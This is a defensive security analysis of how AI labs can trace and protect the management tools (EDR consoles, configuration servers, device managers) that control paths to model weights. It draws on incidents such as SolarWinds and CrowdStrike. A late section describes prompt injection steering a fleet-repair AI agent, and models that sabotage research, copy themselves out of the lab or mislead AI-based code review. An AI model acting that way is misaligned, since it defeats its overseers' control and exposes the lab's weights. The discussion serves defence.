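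Mandiant reported on the same group in June 2024. By then, according to The Cyber Express, the group was creating API keys in CrowdStrike's console to run commands and test its access. Such a key often keeps working after the victim resets the password for the account that created it. Dark Reading's *Scattered Spider Pivots to SaaS Application Attacks* quotes Mandiant's list of applications the group entered without authorisation, which also includes vCenter and the password vault CyberArk.

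Single sign-on, which lets staff open many applications with one login, probably explains some of this reach. Duo's *Scattered Spider Targets SaaS Platforms For Data Exfiltration* quotes Mandiant's finding that the group assigned a compromised account to every application in a victim's Okta system. If the EDR console is one of those applications, anyone who can assign accounts this way may be able to enter it, even if the security team never gave them an account.

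A year later, in July 2025, Microsoft still listed the use of EDR and management tools among the group's recent methods, at a time when the group was attacking airlines. Mandiant's *Defending Against UNC3944* (2025) includes measures against attackers "weaponizing" these tools, such as monitoring the scripts and applications deployed through them. Neither publication describes a new case in detail.

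Microsoft and Mandiant each described the same behaviour from their own investigations, so there is little doubt that attackers use these consoles when they can get into them. However, the evidence concerns a single group and comes from companies that sell security products or services. It includes no count of the victims who lost control of an EDR console, and no case of anyone using one to copy very large files. Octo Tempest had easier sources of bulk data, including cloud storage and code repositories.

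Intruders sometimes bring their own security tools. Sophos' *Velociraptor incident response tool abused for remote access* describes an intrusion in August 2025 in which the attacker installed Velociraptor, a free tool for investigating break-ins. The attacker used it to download a code editor, probably to open a tunnel, and the tunnel set off a security alert. A rule limiting which programs may run on the machine might have prevented this, but tighter access to the victim's own console would not have, because the attacker never used it.

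### The vendor as an administrator

An EDR vendor writes the agent, sends it new versions and detection rules, and in most products also runs the server behind the console. Anyone who can put code into those updates can run it with root or SYSTEM privileges on every customer's machines. A system is as sensitive as the most sensitive thing it can control, so the vendor's build system belongs in the tier zero of every customer that runs the agent on a tier-zero host. Customers can't choose who works on that system and usually can't inspect it.

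The 2020 SolarWinds compromise shows how intruders can use a vendor's update channel to reach its customers. SolarWinds makes Orion, a network monitoring platform that often stores passwords for the equipment it monitors. Intruders whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence officers broke into SolarWinds's build system and inserted a backdoor while the system was compiling Orion. SolarWinds unknowingly signed the backdoored software and began releasing it in ordinary updates in March 2020. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed an affected version.

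The backdoor waited up to two weeks, then identified the victim's network to the attackers so they could decide whether to continue. The White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the attackers went on to compromise, about 0.6% of the number that may have installed the backdoor. Attacking so few helped them stay hidden, because each further break-in risked detection. The security company FireEye exposed the operation in December, almost nine months after the first malicious update, while investigating a breach of its own network.

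The attackers chose their victims by value, so the chance of being pursued was well below 0.6% for a typical customer and far higher for a government ministry. An organisation with something spies want, such as an AI lab, would have to assume that it was among the most likely targets.

CrowdStrike's failure on 19 July 2024 was an accident, but it showed how fast a vendor can affect its customers' machines. CrowdStrike sends out two kinds of update. One is a new version of its agent, and customers could already choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other is a small content file that describes suspicious behaviour for the agent to look for. CrowdStrike considered these files data, not code, and sent them to all customers at once.

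That morning's file required the program to check 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. When it tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list into memory it should not have used. Part of the agent runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error stops the whole machine. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had by then crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but their owners included airlines, hospitals and banks. Withdrawing the file didn't repair machines that could no longer start normally. Technicians had to start many of them by hand in a recovery mode and delete the file, and if the disk was encrypted, they first needed a recovery key. An organisation that kept those keys on a server running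 the same agent could lose access to them as well.

The computers of customers who had chosen to stay a version behind also crashed, because that choice applied only to new versions of the program.

### What vendors have changed

CrowdStrike now releases content files in stages, lets customers decide when to receive them and checks the number of inputs before using them. After the faulty file crashed Windows, Microsoft told the security vendors in its antivirus partner programme to release updates gradually and watch for failures. In 2025 it began testing a way for security products to run outside the Windows kernel and introduced a feature that can remotely repair machines that fail to start. SolarWinds redesigned its build process to compile each release in separate environments and compare the results, so an intruder would have to tamper with all of them in the same way.

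Most of these changes deal with accidents. A staged release will catch an update that crashes machines within minutes, but it would probably have missed a backdoor that did nothing for days and then behaved like ordinary Orion traffic. Moving an agent out of the kernel makes it less likely to crash the machine but doesn't stop anyone from opening a shell through it with SYSTEM privileges. SolarWinds's comparison does address sabotage, but only in the build process. If an intruder gets malicious code into the source files unnoticed, every build will contain it and the results will match.

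### Hosting the console

Some vendors let customers run the EDR console on their own server. The vendor's staff and cloud service then have no part in day-to-day control of the agent, although it still depends on the vendor for updates. The customer can also keep the server off the internet. Mandiant recommends allowing access to security tools and other core management systems only from hardened parts of the network or from administrative workstations, which are locked-down computers used only for privileged work. This restriction is easier to enforce on a server in the customer's own building than on a website.

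In exchange, the customer has to defend a server that can send files to every agent. A flaw in Trend Micro's endpoint security product, Apex One, made its management server a target in May 2026. According to the security blog ZeroHunt, the flaw let an attacker distribute malware from the server to the machines it managed, which would treat the files as genuine updates. Trend Micro confirmed at least one attempt to exploit the flaw, and CISA gave federal agencies until 4 June to install the fix. ZeroHunt calls the flaw's severity score of 6.7 out of 10 misleadingly low, because one server may manage thousands of machines.

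The choice between vendor hosting and self-hosting involves much the same trade-off as for RMM platforms. A vendor will usually patch its own servers sooner than customers patch theirs, as happened with N-central. But an intruder in the vendor's cloud may reach many customers at once, as happened with ConnectWise's Cloud Backup.

Self-hosting is safer only for an organisation that will keep the server closed to the internet and install urgent fixes within a day or two. A small company with no one on duty at weekends is probably better off with the vendor's service. For machines with no internet connection, a local server may be the only way to run the product.

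### The dispute over EDR on the most sensitive hosts

Security specialists disagree about whether domain controllers and similar machines should run an EDR agent. Mandiant wants one on every managed endpoint, and its investigations of Octo Tempest help explain why. The group created new virtual machines inside its victims' networks, and because nothing monitored them, it could load them with tools for stealing passwords and opening tunnels. Armory Castle attacked vCenter from appliances that also had no EDR. An intruder may be able to stay for months on a sensitive host that has no agent.

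Microsoft reports that intruders compromised a high-value asset, such as a domain controller, in more than 78% of the attacks it analysed. It argues that taking a machine's role into account helps an agent assess activity, since a command that is routine on an ordinary server may indicate a break-in on a domain controller. Microsoft says this information let Defender disrupt attacks on high-value assets several days earlier in 40% of the incidents where it was used.

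Opponents see the agent as another way for attackers to get in. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, would install software on a domain controller only if it is necessary and can't run anywhere else. In its assessments, TrustedSec often finds organisations reluctant to admit that the patching team is effectively tier zero because of the team's agent. *AD Fundamentals*, a guide to securing Active Directory, regards any outside system that manages a domain controller, including a security system, as a breach of the tier model.

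Tenable's *Antivirus Detection* goes further and advises against putting EDR, or any other tool with a central console, on domain controllers. It says Microsoft agrees, but that is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's work on adapting Defender to domain controllers. The advice appears in a guide to Tenable's monitoring product, whose files an EDR agent may block or delete, so Tenable has a practical reason to prefer machines without EDR.

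Beasley, an incident response consultant at the directory security company Semperis, considers antivirus and EDR the minimum for a domain controller and would add nothing else except perhaps a log collector, but warns that any agent can give someone "direct command and control" of the machine it runs on. Password vaults, a related kind of product, have already caused this problem. *When the shield becomes the sword* (UgurTGudekli, 2026) reports that Microsoft's incident responders frequently find that a vault meant to protect tier zero has become a quick way into it. In one case, the attacker went from a help desk computer to control of the whole domain in under four hours.

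The disagreement can be put in terms of three quantities. Let p be the yearly chance that an intruder reaches the host by a route that doesn't involve the EDR product, and d the share of those intrusions that the agent would expose in time to prevent the damage. Let q be the yearly chance that someone takes over the host through the agent, its console or its vendor. If the damage is the same either way, installing the agent reduces the overall risk when

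p × d > q.

Suppose p is 4% and the agent would expose half of those intrusions. It is then worth installing only if q is below 2%.

Microsoft's figures don't supply these values. The 78% describes attacks already under way, so it is little help in estimating how likely an attack is. The 40% compares Defender with and without knowledge of the machine's role, but d depends on a comparison between having an agent and having none.

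The inequality suggests why the answer may differ between hosts. A domain controller has to accept connections from most of the network, so p is relatively high. A well-protected weight host accepts connections from a few known machines and runs a few known programs. This lowers p and allows simpler monitoring to catch some of what an EDR agent would, so adding an agent brings less benefit. The case for a full EDR agent is therefore weaker there, even though the host may hold something more valuable.

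### Ways to keep the records and limit the control

An organisation can choose from at least four compromises between a fully empowered agent and no monitoring, though each leaves some of the risk.

| Compromise | What it protects against | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tenant | Theft of an ordinary analyst's account | The vendor, and any login system the two tenants share | Analysts have to follow one attack in two consoles |
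| Remote response off | Shells and scripts from the console | The vendor's updates, and changes that blind the agent | Responders need another way onto the host |
| Delayed updates | Faults that other customers discover first | A backdoor that stays hidden, and the console | Older detection rules and later security fixes |
| Outbound-only logging | Commands from the console | An intruder with root who stops or falsifies the logs | No automatic blocking or isolation |

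A tenant is one customer's separate area in a vendor's cloud service. An organisation can put its sensitive hosts in a second tenant, giving access to a few people and excluding the rest of the security team. The separation fails if both tenants rely on the same Okta administrators, who could give themselves access to either. Copying the sensitive tenant's alerts to the main console over a one-way feed would save analysts some of the work of monitoring two tenants.

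Customers used to turn off remote response mostly through permissions. In its 2023 report on Octo Tempest, Microsoft advised them to restrict who could use live response or change allow lists. Microsoft's *Restrict response actions on high-value assets (preview)* describes a newer, stronger option for critical Windows systems. When connecting a machine to Defender, the customer can block live response, isolation, automated investigation or file collection on it. The agent still records activity and raises alerts. In this restricted mode, nobody can run live response scripts on the machine, even if the customer has allowed live response, and the API enforces the same limits.

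The restriction is hard to reverse from the console. To lift it, someone has to disconnect the machine from Defender and reconnect it with a new installation package. An intruder who holds only a console account can't run that package on the host unless they can use another management tool to do it. If the switch were an ordinary console setting, an intruder with administrator rights could turn it back on.

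Microsoft groups file collection with harmless-looking actions such as antivirus scans, so a customer who allows this basic group still lets people fetch files from the host. Offboarding and exclusions aren't on the list of actions a customer can refuse, so an intruder with the right permissions might still blind the agent. The feature also supports only Windows. A lab whose weight hosts run Linux would need a comparable control from another vendor or have to limit response actions through permissions.

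Delaying updates works well against the kind of failure CrowdStrike had. A two-hour delay on content files would have been enough, since CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty one after 78 minutes. To avoid the Orion backdoor, a customer would have had to hold back the March update until December. An EDR product that far out of date would miss many newer attacks and might contain publicly known flaws. Delaying updates to the most sensitive hosts by a day or so, after less important hosts have run them, gives most of the benefit with little added risk, provided that the organisation can skip the delay for an urgent security fix.

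With outbound-only logging, the host sends its records to a collector and accepts nothing in return. The strictest version uses a data diode, a hardware device that passes data in only one direction. The organisation can no longer stop an attack from the console, so someone has to watch the records and be able to reach the machine quickly by another route. An intruder with root can switch the logging off, but a sudden stop in the records is a warning to anyone watching for it.

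Many log-shipping programs also accept new settings or updates from a central server, which is why Loder counted their consoles as tier 0. The logging is outbound-only if the organisation turns that feature off and installs new versions through the same reviewed process as the host's other software. Logging set up this way removes both the EDR console and the EDR vendor from the control paths to the host, which the other three compromises can't do.

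## How a lab can sort its own tools into tiers

Before an AI lab decides how to protect its management tools, it has to know which ones have a control path to its weights. It can find these tier-zero tools by starting at the weights and tracing control backwards.

### Working backwards from the weights

The lab first lists its weight hosts, and the list may be longer than it expects. A long training run regularly saves checkpoints so that it can restart after a failure. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the American think tank Foundation for American Innovation, points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. RAND, the research organisation that published *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), adds backups and temporary copies that researchers forgot to delete to the list. Any system that holds the keys to encrypted weights belongs there too.

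For each weight host, the lab asks what can run code on it, log in to it or change its configuration, and draws an arrow from each answer to the host. It then asks the same question about every system it has just found. If T(0) is the set of weight hosts, each round gives

T(n+1) = T(n), plus every system with an arrow to something in T(n).

The lab stops when a round adds nothing new. Everything in the final set is tier zero. Groups of people count too, as do the computers they use, because an attacker who controls a technician's laptop can act as the technician.

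Hosts are a better source of arrows than network diagrams, which show only what administrators meant to connect. Evidence from a host includes the agents it runs, the SSH keys it accepts and the servers that supply its updates.

Some of the ways one system can control another don't appear in a list of installed software. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, explains that a BMC works independently of the server's operating system and can change how the server boots or install new firmware. Anyone who controls the BMCs may therefore be able to take over the servers.

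The lab can also overlook its job scheduler, whose purpose is to run code on training hosts, because researchers think of it as a research tool. RAND reports that flaws in Ray, a framework many leading AI companies use to run their workloads, let attackers compromise models and steal computing power. It also reports that hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, exposed their consoles for Kubernetes, which runs software across many servers, to the internet without a password.

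### A worked example

Suppose a lab keeps its weights in one store, which its training hosts can read. A configuration server controls those hosts. The code it applies comes from a repository, a build runner deploys that code, and administrators operate the server from the same laptops they use for email. One EDR console covers all the hosts and laptops. The help desk runs a device manager that covers all the laptops. One identity provider signs people in to every console.

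| Round | What the lab finds | Why it has a control path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training hosts | They read the weight store |
| 2 | Configuration server, EDR console | Each can run code on the training hosts |
| 3 | Repository, build runner, administrators' everyday laptops, identity provider | Each can control the configuration server; the identity provider can also let someone in to the EDR console |
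| 4 | Device manager | It can run code on the administrators' laptops |
| 5 | Help desk | It operates the device manager |

Nine systems or groups have a path to the weights. The laptops of ordinary staff don't, because they control no other system, though the EDR console and the device manager control them. This assumes that ordinary staff can't merge code into the repository or operate any of the consoles.

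The help desk is the least obvious entry because its technicians have no account on any server, so a review of who has permission to read the weight store would miss them. But someone with a technician's login could use the device manager to run a script on an administrator's laptop, wait for the administrator to sign in to the configuration server, and use that session to copy the weights from a training host. The route has five steps, but each one uses a tool's normal functions.

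The example leaves out the vendors' build systems, which the lab should also record even though it can't manage them.

### Replacing large systems with small ones

The lab now gives its administrators separate workstations for privileged work and manages them with a small device manager that covers only those workstations. It also sets up a second EDR tenant and a separate identity system for the cluster and the workstations. The repository, the build runner and the configuration server accept administrative logins only from these workstations.

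| Function | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | Training hosts | Training hosts |
| Configuring the hosts | Configuration server | Configuration server |
| Storing the configuration code | Repository | Repository |
| Deploying the code | Build runner | Build runner |
| Administrators' computers | Everyday laptops | Separate workstations |
| Managing those computers | Company device manager | Workstation device manager |
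| Operating the device manager | Help desk | The administrators themselves |
| Endpoint security | Company EDR console | Separate EDR tenant |
| Signing in | Company identity provider | Administrative identity system |

The number of systems or groups with a path to the weights falls only from nine to eight, because the administrators on the right-hand side are already represented by their workstations. If the lab judged the project by this count, it would conclude that it had spent a lot of money for very little benefit.

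The count is a bad measure because the systems differ in how easily an attacker can reach them. The company's identity provider has to accept logins from every employee, wherever they are. Its device manager has to work for people who travel, lose laptops and forget passwords, and the help desk has to take calls from strangers who say they are employees. Octo Tempest often got in by making such calls. The replacements serve perhaps 30 people who work from known machines, so the lab can block connections from everywhere else and ask those people to put up with strict rules.

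Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of taking over each of the four systems that stay the same, and a 3% chance for each of the five company-wide systems and everyday groups. If these chances are independent, the chance that the attacker takes over at least one of the nine is

1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.97⁵ = 17.5%.

If the four small replacements are as hard to attack as the other tier-zero systems, the chance for the new set of eight is

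1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7%.

The risk falls by more than half, although there is only one fewer system. Real takeovers aren't independent, since one stolen password may open several systems, and a neglected replacement could easily be weaker than the system it replaced. Tiering helps mainly by replacing large, exposed systems with small ones that the lab has the resources to defend, and it works only if the lab keeps doing so.

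The company-wide tools still need protection. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the earlier framework to the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. Unlike weights, these are spread across source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a thief can learn some of them from a single screen. The ordinary laptops excluded from the weight diagram therefore hold some of this knowledge. If the lab repeats the procedure for its research secrets, the new diagram will include the company's device manager and EDR console. These two tools belong in a second tier, below the tools that control the weights but well above the meeting-room booking system.

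### One forgotten arrow

Suppose the purchasing department enrols every new computer in the company's device manager before handing it over, and nobody unenrols one of the new administrative workstations. The device manager can still run code on that workstation, and through it on the configuration server and the training hosts.

Several other paths return with it. The help desk operates the device manager, and the company's identity provider controls who can sign in to it. The company's EDR console covers the help desk's laptops, so someone at that console can act as a technician. Adding these four systems or groups back to the eight makes twelve, three more than before the lab began, because the lab now depends on both the original tools and the second set it bought. With the invented figures above, the yearly chance of at least one takeover rises to 18.3%, slightly worse than the original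 17.5%.

Administrators' everyday laptops stay out of the twelve only if nobody runs a company-wide console from one. If an administrator still manages the company's identity provider from the laptop they use for email, that laptop is the thirteenth.

Arrows are easy to create and forget because each one usually has a sensible purpose. The asset team wants a complete inventory, so it installs its agent on the workstations. Someone sets the new identity system to send account recovery links to the administrator's ordinary email address, which the company's identity provider controls. Arrows can also come from a mistake in a single permission. RAND cites a 2023 case in which Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including workstation backups containing passwords and keys, because an access token for cloud storage covered more than its creator intended.

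The lab can catch some of these with little effort by searching the company's device manager, EDR console and backup system for the names of its tier-zero machines. Every match is an arrow between that system and a tier-zero machine. This search won't find the recovery email, so the lab should also repeat the whole procedure periodically, and require anyone who installs an agent or creates a service account in tier zero to say what will control it.

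### Three policies for weight hosts

The lab in the example uses a configuration server for its training hosts. It could instead run no general fleet tool on those hosts, or use one server to manage them and the company's other machines.

To do without a configuration management system, engineers build a complete disk image containing the operating system and everything a weight host needs, sign it, and start each host from it. To change a host, they build a new image and restart the host from that. The hosts don't need an agent that accepts instructions, and no configuration server holds a key that gives access to every machine. From its third security level (SL3) upwards, RAND recommends that labs keep a read-only reference copy of security-relevant software and frequently compare running systems with it. This comparison is much simpler if every host starts from the same image.

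This doesn't remove every control path, because whoever can build and sign the image controls every host that starts from it. The BMCs that restart the hosts also become more important. The policy may also be hard to follow on a large cluster. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in AI data centres fails daily, sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a training run lasting several weeks. Engineers in that position want a quick way to run a command on every host. If the lab doesn't provide one, somebody may pass around an SSH key, which would be worse than a well-run configuration server.

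Under the second policy, the lab runs a separate configuration server, repository and build runner for the weight hosts alone, much as SpecterOps advises for SCCM. The separate server will have the same software flaws as the company's other one, but office laptops can't connect to it, so an attacker has to get into the cluster's network before exploiting them. The lab has to patch and monitor two installations, and the smaller one may get less attention. A lab that is serious about its weights probably has enough staff for this, since RAND expects a lab at SL3 to have a security team of at least two dozen people.

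The cheapest policy is to share one server and require a second person to approve any job that touches a weight host. This protects well against a careless engineer or a single stolen login, but the server itself usually enforces the approval. The attackers who exploited Salt in 2020 sent commands without logging in, so an approval step in the normal interface would not have stopped them. It also would not stop someone who uses a copied SSH key from a network location that the hosts accept. Sharing also brings more systems into tier zero. If the company's website team has its own code repository for the same server, a malicious change there may give an attacker control of the server, and with it the weight hosts.

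A dedicated server is the best default for training clusters. Signed images suit machines that change less often, such as the weight store and the servers that answer users' requests. They may also suit a small lab with only a few weight hosts and nobody to run a second server. A shared server with approvals is reasonable while the lab builds something better.

### Pipelines and AI agents with fleet credentials

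A build runner with an SSH key for the training hosts belongs in the same tier as the configuration server, and so does a nightly script with an API token for the cluster's EDR tenant. Labs can easily miss these programs in an access review because no employee logs in as them, and some will still be in place after the project they were written for has ended.

The same rule applies to AI agents. If the lab lets an AI agent use the configuration server at night to diagnose and repair failed training hosts, the agent is in tier zero, and so is everyone who can change its instructions, its tools or the model it runs on. If another company hosts that model, the company has a control path to the lab's weights.

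An AI agent also differs from a script in that text it reads can change what it does. Guo and Tomlinson describe prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model input that overrides its original instructions, and consider language models particularly vulnerable because they usually have to handle untrusted input. For an AI agent that repairs servers, this input could include error messages, the documentation of an open-source package or a ticket from an employee. In the example, the laptops of ordinary staff had no path to the weights, but every one of them may now have a path if every employee can submit tickets that the AI agent reads.

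A lab that uses its own model for this work also creates a loop in which the training hosts can alter the model, the model can control the configuration server, and the configuration server controls the training hosts. The most direct threat is then a model that misuses its access without any outside attacker. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for labs that expect attacks from the most capable states, treats models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab as a form of insider threat. Guo and Tomlinson also call AI agents "insiders". Neither draft has rules for an AI agent that operates the fleet.

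The SL5 draft contains a useful model for limiting an AI agent's control over a fleet. It keeps the weights in isolated networks called Weight Enclaves and lets AI models write and run research experiments only outside them, in confined environments with limited privileges. Code can enter an enclave only after it has been tested and signed. A lab could treat fleet changes the same way by letting the AI agent read logs and propose changes to the repository, but not merge them or hold credentials for the hosts. The agent would then have about as much control as an engineer without merge rights.

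That depends on the reviewers reading the proposals. An AI agent can write more changes in an hour than a person can check in a day, and a tired reviewer may start to approve them unread. Giving the review to a second AI agent doesn't solve this, because text that misleads one agent may well mislead the other, especially if both run on the same model. Thiergart and colleagues warn about code designed to compromise AI-based review. RAND's SL3 rule requires at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code, and a lab that counts an AI agent as one of the two has weakened that rule.

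RAND's fourth level adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that gives access to the weights takes effect, so that several people can see the change and block it. The same delay would be useful when AI agents propose changes to weight hosts. But it would rule out overnight repairs, so the lab would need a short list of safe actions that an AI agent can trigger at once, such as restarting a failed host from its existing signed image.

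### What RAND's security levels require

RAND's levels run from SL1, for defence against amateurs, to SL5, for defence against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. None assigns a tier to management tools. Several requirements do apply to these tools if a lab considers control paths, but a lab that reads the requirements more narrowly could miss this.

At SL2, RAND treats access to "any code or configuration files that affect the security of the system" as sensitive. A repository of playbooks for servers that hold model weights fits that description. Only staff who need the repository should have access, they should log in with hardware security keys, and the lab should log their actions in a record that nobody can edit.

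SL3 requires much more. No third-party service may have access to the weights, and authorised users may work with them only through interfaces that make copying difficult. Although RAND doesn't say so, a strict reading of these rules forbids a vendor-hosted EDR console that can open a root shell on a weight host, and also an ordinary configuration server with root access there unless something else keeps root from reading the weights.

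It also allows no more than 20 people to copy the weights. In the worked example, a lab could meet that limit on paper by giving 20 researchers permission, while every help desk technician had a path to the same files. The limit protects the weights much better if the lab counts everyone who can operate a tier-zero tool.

RAND's recommendations on security products partly conflict. At SL2, RAND recommends extended detection and response (XDR), which is broader than EDR. At SL4, it recommends continuous checks for compromise on every device with access and names CrowdStrike and Mandiant as possible suppliers, but it also bars third parties from the protected area that holds the weights. A lab could reconcile these by running the product on its own isolated server, but RAND doesn't discuss how. RAND knew that attackers can misuse these products, since its catalogue of past attacks includes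 the 2022 breach of Uber, in which an intruder with an employee's credentials got into the company's console for SentinelOne, an EDR product, and ran code on more machines.

RAND's update deadlines are also too long for management servers. At SL3, a lab has seven days to install critical security updates on production systems. Attackers were breaking into Salt masters within four days of the fix in 2020, and in August 2026 they exploited a vCenter flaw five days after its disclosure, so in either case a lab could have met the deadline and still lost control of its fleet.

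From SL4 upwards, the design removes many of these problems. Everything that passes between the protected area and the outside world has to go through simple hardware that can't run arbitrary code and accepts only a few kinds of request, such as a query to the model. A configuration server outside the area can't send commands through this hardware, so the lab has to move its management tools inside and protect them along with the weights.

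### What the newer drafts add

The SL5 standard comes from a task force that includes security engineers from AI labs. Its first draft, dated March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. It has no section on fleet tools, device managers or EDR consoles. The task force plans to build later versions on existing government baselines, so the omission doesn't mean it considers these tools unimportant.

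Some of the draft's requirements would still change the diagram. The network for developing and training protected models has no connection to the outside, which rules out any cloud-hosted console. Inside a Weight Enclave, only approved and signed software can run, and nobody can write and run code interactively. Two people must authorise certain privileged commands, and for operations on the weights one of them must be from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Each lab decides which other commands count as privileged. It could include every command from its configuration server, but the draft doesn't require that.

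The most ambitious requirement would close a path to the weights that RAND's lower levels and the three policies above leave open. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that decrypt the weights only inside the chip and block the host from reading them, even if an intruder has full control of the host. Root access to a training host would then no longer be enough to read the weights, so the configuration server would matter less for theft, though an intruder could still use it to stop training. Current chips don't achieve this. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on the host's main processor, and that an attacker may be able to combine several permitted operations to get data out.

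NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, divides an AI data centre into four zones for computing, storage, access and management. The Management Zone contains the systems that configure hosts, manage identities, schedule jobs and monitor security, and the BMCs connect to it through their own network. The description of this zone fits a lab's tier-zero tools well, at least those inside the data centre.

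The draft's protective measures don't match the description. It has a section on strengthening the Access Zone, where users' requests arrive, but none on strengthening the Management Zone. Its advice to continuously verify every user and device applies everywhere. It also recommends human approval for critical actions, but its example is putting a model into production. It places security monitoring in the same zone as the tools that control the hosts. If a lab copies that layout without dividing the zone further, an intruder who takes over the zone could control both the fleet and the records of what happened to it.

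The draft is voluntary and was open for comment until 25 September 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications became conditions of government contracts, and says this one may too. A section on protecting the Management Zone could therefore affect many more companies than the few that train the largest models.

Only the Foundation for American Innovation uses the term "Tier-0". It recommends that operators classify the management plane as a "Tier-0 network", isolate it, monitor it where possible, restrict access to the BMCs and vet firmware suppliers, because a compromise of the management plane can spread across a whole cluster. It also found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training, so labs have to treat their clusters like ordinary data centres or invent their own controls.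 It names BMCs and the systems that manage jobs, firmware and the cluster's internal network as components of the management plane. In the worked example, a lab that protected all of these would still have left a path from the help desk through an administrator's laptop.

### Evidence about the labs themselves

None of these documents describes how a particular lab arranges its management tools. In one of them, Thiergart and colleagues thank contributors including Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and OpenAI's chief information security officer, but add that the contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

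In a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart, who directs the Security Level 5 task force, said that labs' security levels were not public, but estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3, and that a few might have begun on parts of SL4. The project's page at the Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, adds that current best practice at such labs doesn't reach SL5. These judgements are informed, because the task force works closely with lab staff, but they come from people whose project is to raise security, and they aren't broken down by lab.

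Even from an accurate estimate, we would learn little about consoles. A lab could satisfy most of SL3 without checking whether its help desk has a path to the weights, because RAND's levels don't require that check. On the other hand, a lab may have separated its tools carefully and chosen not to publish this. RAND advises labs at SL4 to treat information about significant parts of their weight security as sensitive, and a list of the products that control a training cluster would help an attacker.

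A lab could publish useful information without naming any products. It could say whether it has traced the control paths to its weights, how many people and AI agents can operate the tools on those paths, and whether the paths still include any company-wide tool.

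## Which controls stop which kind of takeover

After tracing the control paths to its weights, a lab has to protect the tools on those paths, and the right protection depends on how an attacker would take over each tool. Attackers exploited server flaws in the Salt and N-central cases, appear to have used stolen credentials at Stryker, and worked through a compromised provider in the HPE intrusion. A lab also has to plan for a malicious insider, such as an administrator who uses their own access to copy the weights.

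### Keeping attackers away from the console

Network isolation restricts a management server to connections from machines that need it, so an attacker on the internet can't exploit a flaw in the server, even one that nobody else has discovered. Mandiant recommends isolating core management systems and setting an alert for when anything unusual tries to connect to them directly. Isolation does less against an attacker who already controls a managed host that has to reach the server, and it doesn't stop the commands the server sends out.

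A customer can restrict who signs in to a vendor's cloud console and from where, even though it can't put its own firewall around the console. Three days after the Stryker attack, Microsoft (2026) advised Intune customers to accept privileged sign-ins only from devices that comply with the organisation's security rules and, where feasible, only from trusted networks. But Intune itself reports whether a device complies, so an intruder who already controls Intune may be able to make their own computer pass.

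Administrative workstations keep privileged sessions off the laptops that people use for email. After a person signs in, the browser holds a session token that works in place of the password and second factor until the token expires, and malware on the computer can copy it. TrustedSec's *The Privileged Roles Nobody Talks About* describes administrators who run Intune from a standard laptop with 40 browser tabs open and extensions of doubtful origin. Separate workstations help only if the console also rejects sign-ins from every other computer, because otherwise an attacker can use a stolen password from anywhere.

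Phishing-resistant sign-in usually relies on a hardware security key. The key's response works only for the website that requested it, so a fake login page can't pass it on to the real one. Mandiant also counts phone prompts that ask for a matching number as phishing-resistant, but a fake page can show the victim the right number. Mandiant recommends security keys for privileged accounts.

A security key doesn't protect the session token after sign-in. An attacker can also get around the key by persuading the help desk to register a new one. Mandiant advises help desks to verify people on camera or in person before changing a privileged account's sign-in method, and to confirm risky requests by calling a registered number. API tokens need separate protection because programs use them without anyone signing in.

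### Limiting what one login can do

With just-in-time access, an account has no special rights until its owner activates a role for a particular task. TrustedSec's *Hardening Intune* suggests a maximum of four hours for Intune roles and one hour for Global Administrator. Someone who activates an Intune role for four hours a day, five days a week, has those rights for 20 of 168 hours, or about 12% of the time. A token stolen at a random moment will therefore usually give the thief much less access.

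An intruder who can stay on the administrator's computer only has to wait for the next activation. The HPE intruders stayed in their victim's network for months. If activation requires only the administrator's sign-in, an intruder who can sign in as the administrator can also activate the role. Requiring another person's approval makes this harder.

Narrow roles limit which actions an administrator can take and on which machines. For example, a help desk employee might be able to restart laptops in one country but not erase laptops anywhere. The settings are easy to misread. Microsoft describes Intune's scope tags as limiting what administrators can see and do, but *Tier Breakers*, a slide deck from the 2026 TROOPERS security conference, describes them as limiting only what administrators can see. According to the slides, a separate setting called scope groups determines which users and devices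 an administrator can target. An organisation should therefore test a role by trying to use it on a device outside its scope.

A narrow role offers little protection if it includes permission to run scripts as root or to edit roles. It also doesn't restrict an attacker who exploits a flaw to send commands without using anyone's role.

### Multi Admin Approval in Intune

Second-person approval is meant to prevent one account from doing serious damage alone. Intune's version is Multi Admin Approval. According to Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval*, an organisation creates a separate policy, with a group of approvers, for each type of change it wants to protect. These types include device actions (wiping, retiring and deleting), apps, scripts for Windows machines, configuration, compliance rules and administrators' roles.

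When an administrator submits a protected change, Intune holds it and prompts for a written justification. Someone in the approver group then accepts or rejects the request. If they accept it, the first administrator must select "Complete" before Intune makes the change. Nobody, including a Global Administrator, can approve their own request. A request that nobody acts on expires after three days.

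Protecting only the wipe command leaves other ways to do damage. *Multi Admin Approval in Intune* (Reinhard, 2026) recommends requiring approval for every available type of action, because an attacker who can't erase a device may send it a malicious script. Microsoft's list of these types mentions scripts only for Windows, so a lab that uses Macs should check whether one administrator can still run a script on all of them.

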